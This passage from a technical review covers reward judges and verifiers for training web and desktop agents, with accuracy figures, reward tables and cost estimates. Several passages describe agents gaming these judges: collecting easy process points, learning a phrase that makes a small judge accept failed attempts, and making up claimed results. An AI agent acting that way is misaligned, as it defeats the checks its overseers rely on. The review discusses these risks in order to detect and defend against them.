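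Lù and Reddy used the judge to select attempts for a 9-billion-parameter agent to imitate. With 600 attempts in each training set, the agent succeeded on 37.8% of WebArena tasks when the judge had hints and 35.4% when it didn't. The difference is about nine tasks out of 381, and they haven't measured the judge's false successes against human labels. Still, a hint adds almost no compute to a verdict, and it should help most when the final page is ambiguous. On live websites, hints that mention prices or availability would go out of date.

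### Separate scores for process and outcome

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, go much further with written criteria. Their Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2 and gives each attempt two scores. The outcome score is the usual yes or no. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

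Suppose the criteria for the dentist task give 2 points for finding a dentist, 3 for the five-star rating and 5 for being the closest to 98011. The agent in Quincy would get a process score of 0.5 and fail on outcome. An agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it could get a process score of 1.0 but would still fail on outcome, because the user got nothing.

When all five attempts in a group fail, GRPO normally drops the group because the rewards are equal. Process scores could let training favor the better attempts, but they could also teach an agent to collect the easy points and stop. Rosset and colleagues didn't train an agent, so neither effect has been measured.

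Rosset and colleagues found that when models write the criteria for judging an attempt, they often add requirements that the user never stated. A model that writes and scores the criteria in a single call also tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did, so the researchers write the criteria before the verifier sees the attempt. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, examines the most relevant screenshots, and scores the attempt once with them and once without. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the agent made up.

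They compared the verifier's outcome scores with human labels on two sets of web attempts:

| Judge | Failures accepted, 140 attempts | Successes rejected, 140 attempts | Failures accepted, 106 attempts | Successes rejected, 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

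The 106 attempts are the fairer test because the researchers developed the verifier on the other set. On these attempts, the verifier accepted far fewer failures than either version of WebJudge. It also rejected nearly a third of the successes, but that is only about five attempts, because the published figures imply about 17 successes. Giving WebJudge a stronger model made it stricter on both sets but did not produce the same improvement.

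People also mistake failures for successes. After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators of the 106 attempts changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled as successes and rejected eight. Rosset and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, but a small judge's measured precision depends on who labels the attempts used to test it.

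The verifier makes about 65 model calls to judge an attempt with 47 screenshots. Shorter attempts need fewer, but making dozens of calls to a large model for each of 43,200 attempts would cost far more than the single GPT-4.1 verdicts that a small judge replaces. It might be more practical to have the verifier label a few thousand attempts, then train a small model to reach the same verdicts in one call. Rosset and colleagues did not test this.

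### Inspecting the environment after the attempt

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs, so handling it more carefully won't help. If the last screenshots don't show whether an order went through, a judge could open the order page and check.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN that does this in three stages, starting with the cheapest:

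1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, without the agent's plans and opinions.
2. If that isn't enough, it looks up earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it operates the computer itself, for example by opening a settings page or running a command to inspect a file.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier, VAGEN's verdicts matched people's on 92.9% of another Claude agent's desktop attempts, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that used only the record of each attempt. Most of the advantage came from the last stage. When Cui and colleagues removed the tools for operating the computer, agreement with the benchmark's own checks fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, close to ZeroGUI's 77.2%.

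The advantage carried over to agent training. A 7-billion-parameter agent that started at 22.4% on OSWorld reached 34.3% with VAGEN's rewards and 30.5% with the next best judge's. But these were desktop tasks, and VAGEN took an average of about 17 steps to check each attempt. Yang and colleagues' agent needs 9 to 14 steps for a web task, so that much checking could more than double the steps per attempt, and it would also require running a large verifier.

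VeriCUA, the 4-billion-parameter judge described earlier, is designed to get the same benefit with less computation. It lists three to five criteria and marks each as met, violated or uncertain. If any is violated, it marks the attempt as failed. Otherwise, if some are uncertain, the judge can send a second model, the probe, to check them. It can do this up to twice, with up to 15 steps each time.

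Wang and colleagues train the judge to decide when a probe is worthwhile. The reward depends on whether the verdict matches OSWorld's own check and whether the judge used the probe:

| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right with probability p if it decided at once and with probability q after probing. Leaving undecided cases aside, the expected rewards are

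without a probe: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

with a probe: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Probing therefore increases the expected reward when q is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. At 90% confidence, the judge should never probe, because q would have to exceed 1.13. At 70%, it should probe if doing so raises the chance of a correct verdict above 79%. At 50%, the threshold is only 45%, so the judge may probe even when that isn't expected to make its verdict more accurate. The reward thus trains the judge to stop when the record is clear and to probe when it is guessing.

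Wang and colleagues compare each reward with the average over different attempts in the same batch. GRPO would compare several evaluations of the same attempt, which doesn't work here because a probe can change the computer's state.

The trained judge agreed with OSWorld's checks on 82.0% of stored attempts, up from 73.7% before training. VAGEN's method with the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model reached 65.3%, so a small judge probably needs training before it can use this kind of access well. The probe matters less, since replacing the 35-billion-parameter probe with a 4-billion-parameter one made no measurable difference.

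The web results are much weaker. On 100 attempts from WebArena-Verified, the trained judge agreed with the checks 62.75% of the time, compared with 61.5% before training and 58.5% for a prompted GPT-5.4. With so few attempts, none of these differences is reliable. A judge with 62.75% agreement is a poor source of rewards, though training on web tasks might help, since Wang and colleagues trained it only on desktop tasks.

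Most of the saving would remain. While VeriCUA was supplying rewards to the desktop agent, it tried to use the probe on only 4.3% of attempts, which adds at most about 1.3 steps per attempt on average. But this also means the probe can't have changed more than 4.3% of the verdicts.

Live websites would add some practical problems. The verifier needs the agent's own browser session, because another session may have a different cart or login. It also has to avoid changing anything, since on a live site it could accidentally make a real purchase. Wang and colleagues instruct their web probe not to buy, send, edit or delete anything, and to stay on the test sites.

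### Adding other signals to the verdict

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpAgent*, train web agents with a hybrid reward made up of three parts. A format reward checks that the agent writes its reasoning and action correctly. WebJudge scores the whole attempt from 1 to 5 for task completion, valid actions and efficiency. A set of rules then evaluates each step:

1. If the action failed, the agent gets a small penalty, such as −0.001.
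2. If the web address changed or the agent clicked on a working element, there is no penalty.
3. If the screen stayed exactly the same, the agent gets the penalty.
4. In the remaining cases, a vision model compares the page before and after the action and penalizes the step if it sees no progress.

WebJudge can also give −1 for task completion when a login page or network failure stopped the agent. Guo and colleagues drop these attempts from training, so the agent doesn't learn from failures it couldn't have prevented.

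The rules can discourage useless clicks, but they can't catch most false successes. In the dentist example, every click worked, so the agent would have received no penalty for searching in the wrong town.

The small penalties may also have a larger effect than their size suggests. Suppose five failed attempts get the same score from the judge, and one of them also has a single penalty of −0.001. If training adds the penalty to the score and applies the usual GRPO formula, the penalized attempt gets an advantage of −2.0 and the others get +0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny difference into a full-sized update, so the agent learns to avoid the penalty while still failing the task. It might be better to drop groups whose verdicts are all equal before adding the penalties.

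The combined reward can clearly train a web agent, but we don't know how much the rules added to WebJudge's verdicts. Guo and colleagues compared the trained agent only with the untrained one and with other methods, and ran no ablation that separates the three parts of the reward. On WebArena, a 32-billion-parameter agent went from solving 27.4% of tasks to 38.1%, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. It had trained on the test tasks themselves, though without seeing the answers. On 87 live websites, a larger agent's average score rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5, but WebJudge had supplied both the training rewards and these scores.

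### Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge

A small judge could decide the easy cases itself and pass the others on. It couldn't discard the harder cases, as the agreement filtering for OS-Shepherd's training data does with disputed attempts, because a training run needs a verdict on every attempt.

Sending uncertain cases to a large judge has worked for judging text. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with a fast reward model that compares pairs of answers and sends the pairs it is uncertain about to a large judge. This gave better results than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

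The savings from sending only some cases to a large judge depend on the small judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports tests with Claude Opus as the large judge on LLMBar and JudgeBench, two benchmarks for evaluating text. On LLMBar, Opus alone was right 91.7% of the time, and the small model Kev-4B had to send it 80% of cases to come within a percentage point of that accuracy. With a stronger first judge, Jev 1.14, accuracy reached 90.7% with 10% of cases sent to Opus, at 15% of the cost of using Opus alone. On the harder JudgeBench, Jev sent 60% of cases to Opus and accuracy was 2 points below that of Opus alone.

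Neither study involves web agents, and the web-agent projects discussed here don't appear to have tried it during training. But the cost is easy to estimate. A run by Yang and colleagues needs 43,200 verdicts, so checking 10% of them means 4,320 calls to the large judge. The table uses the prices given earlier and OS-Shepherd-9B's market rate for the small judge.

| Who judges the attempts | Cost per run |
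|---|---|
| Small judge only | $58 |
| Small judge, with GPT-4.1 checking 10% | $113 |
| Small judge, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking 10% | $423 |
| GPT-4.1 only | $545 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 only | $3,650 |

If a laboratory has a large judge check 10% of the attempts, it loses about a tenth of the saving from using the small model, whichever large judge it uses. Having the best judge check a tenth of the attempts can cost less than having GPT-4.1 judge them all.

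The gain in accuracy would probably be modest. Suppose the small judge is right 86% of the time overall but only half the time on the 4,320 attempts it passes to the large judge. If the large judge gets 70% of those right, about what Opus achieved on OSReward's hard cases, there are 864 more correct verdicts and overall accuracy rises from 86% to 88%. If the laboratory instead picked the 10% of attempts to pass on at random, the gain would be only about 0.4 points.

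Uncertainty is also hard to measure. WebRL's reward model compares the probabilities of YES and NO, so a close result indicates uncertainty. OpenWebRL-Judge writes its reasoning first, and by the time it reaches the verdict, it may give a wrong answer a probability close to 1. A laboratory could run such a judge three times and pass on the attempts where the verdicts differ, but that would triple the $58 cost.

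The most dangerous errors may never reach the large judge. If an agent learns a phrase that makes the small judge confidently accept a failed attempt, the system won't send that attempt to the large judge. Some of the large judge's checks should therefore go to randomly chosen attempts that the small judge accepted.

### Relabeling new attempts and retraining the judge

Random checks can also show whether the judge is getting worse as the agent changes. In Yang and colleagues' setup, a 10% sample is about 48 attempts per round of training. If the small judge accepted half of them and its true precision is 80%, one round estimates its precision with a margin of error of about 16 points, too wide to act on. Pooling ten rounds reduces the margin to about 5 points, enough to notice a serious decline early in the 90-round run.

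Over the whole run, the checks would produce 4,320 new labels, about a third as many as OpenWebRL-Judge was originally trained on. The laboratory could retrain the judge on the old and new labels together. The new labels could include examples of tricks that the agent had learned to use against this judge. One training pass over the new labels would cost roughly $90 in computing, at the rate assumed earlier for training the student.

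The new judge should take over between rounds, so that the same version scores all five attempts in a group. Otherwise an attempt could get a higher reward only because a more lenient judge scored it. *RLAnything* showed that a judge can keep learning alongside a computer-using agent, but it didn't test a small web judge trained with occasional labels from a large one.

Relabeling can't fix mistakes that the large judge also makes. Only people or a rule-based check can reveal those. Reviewing 100 accepted attempts at 16 minutes each would take one person about 27 hours and would measure precision to within about 8 points. That is a lot of work to do every round, but reasonable once or twice in a run.
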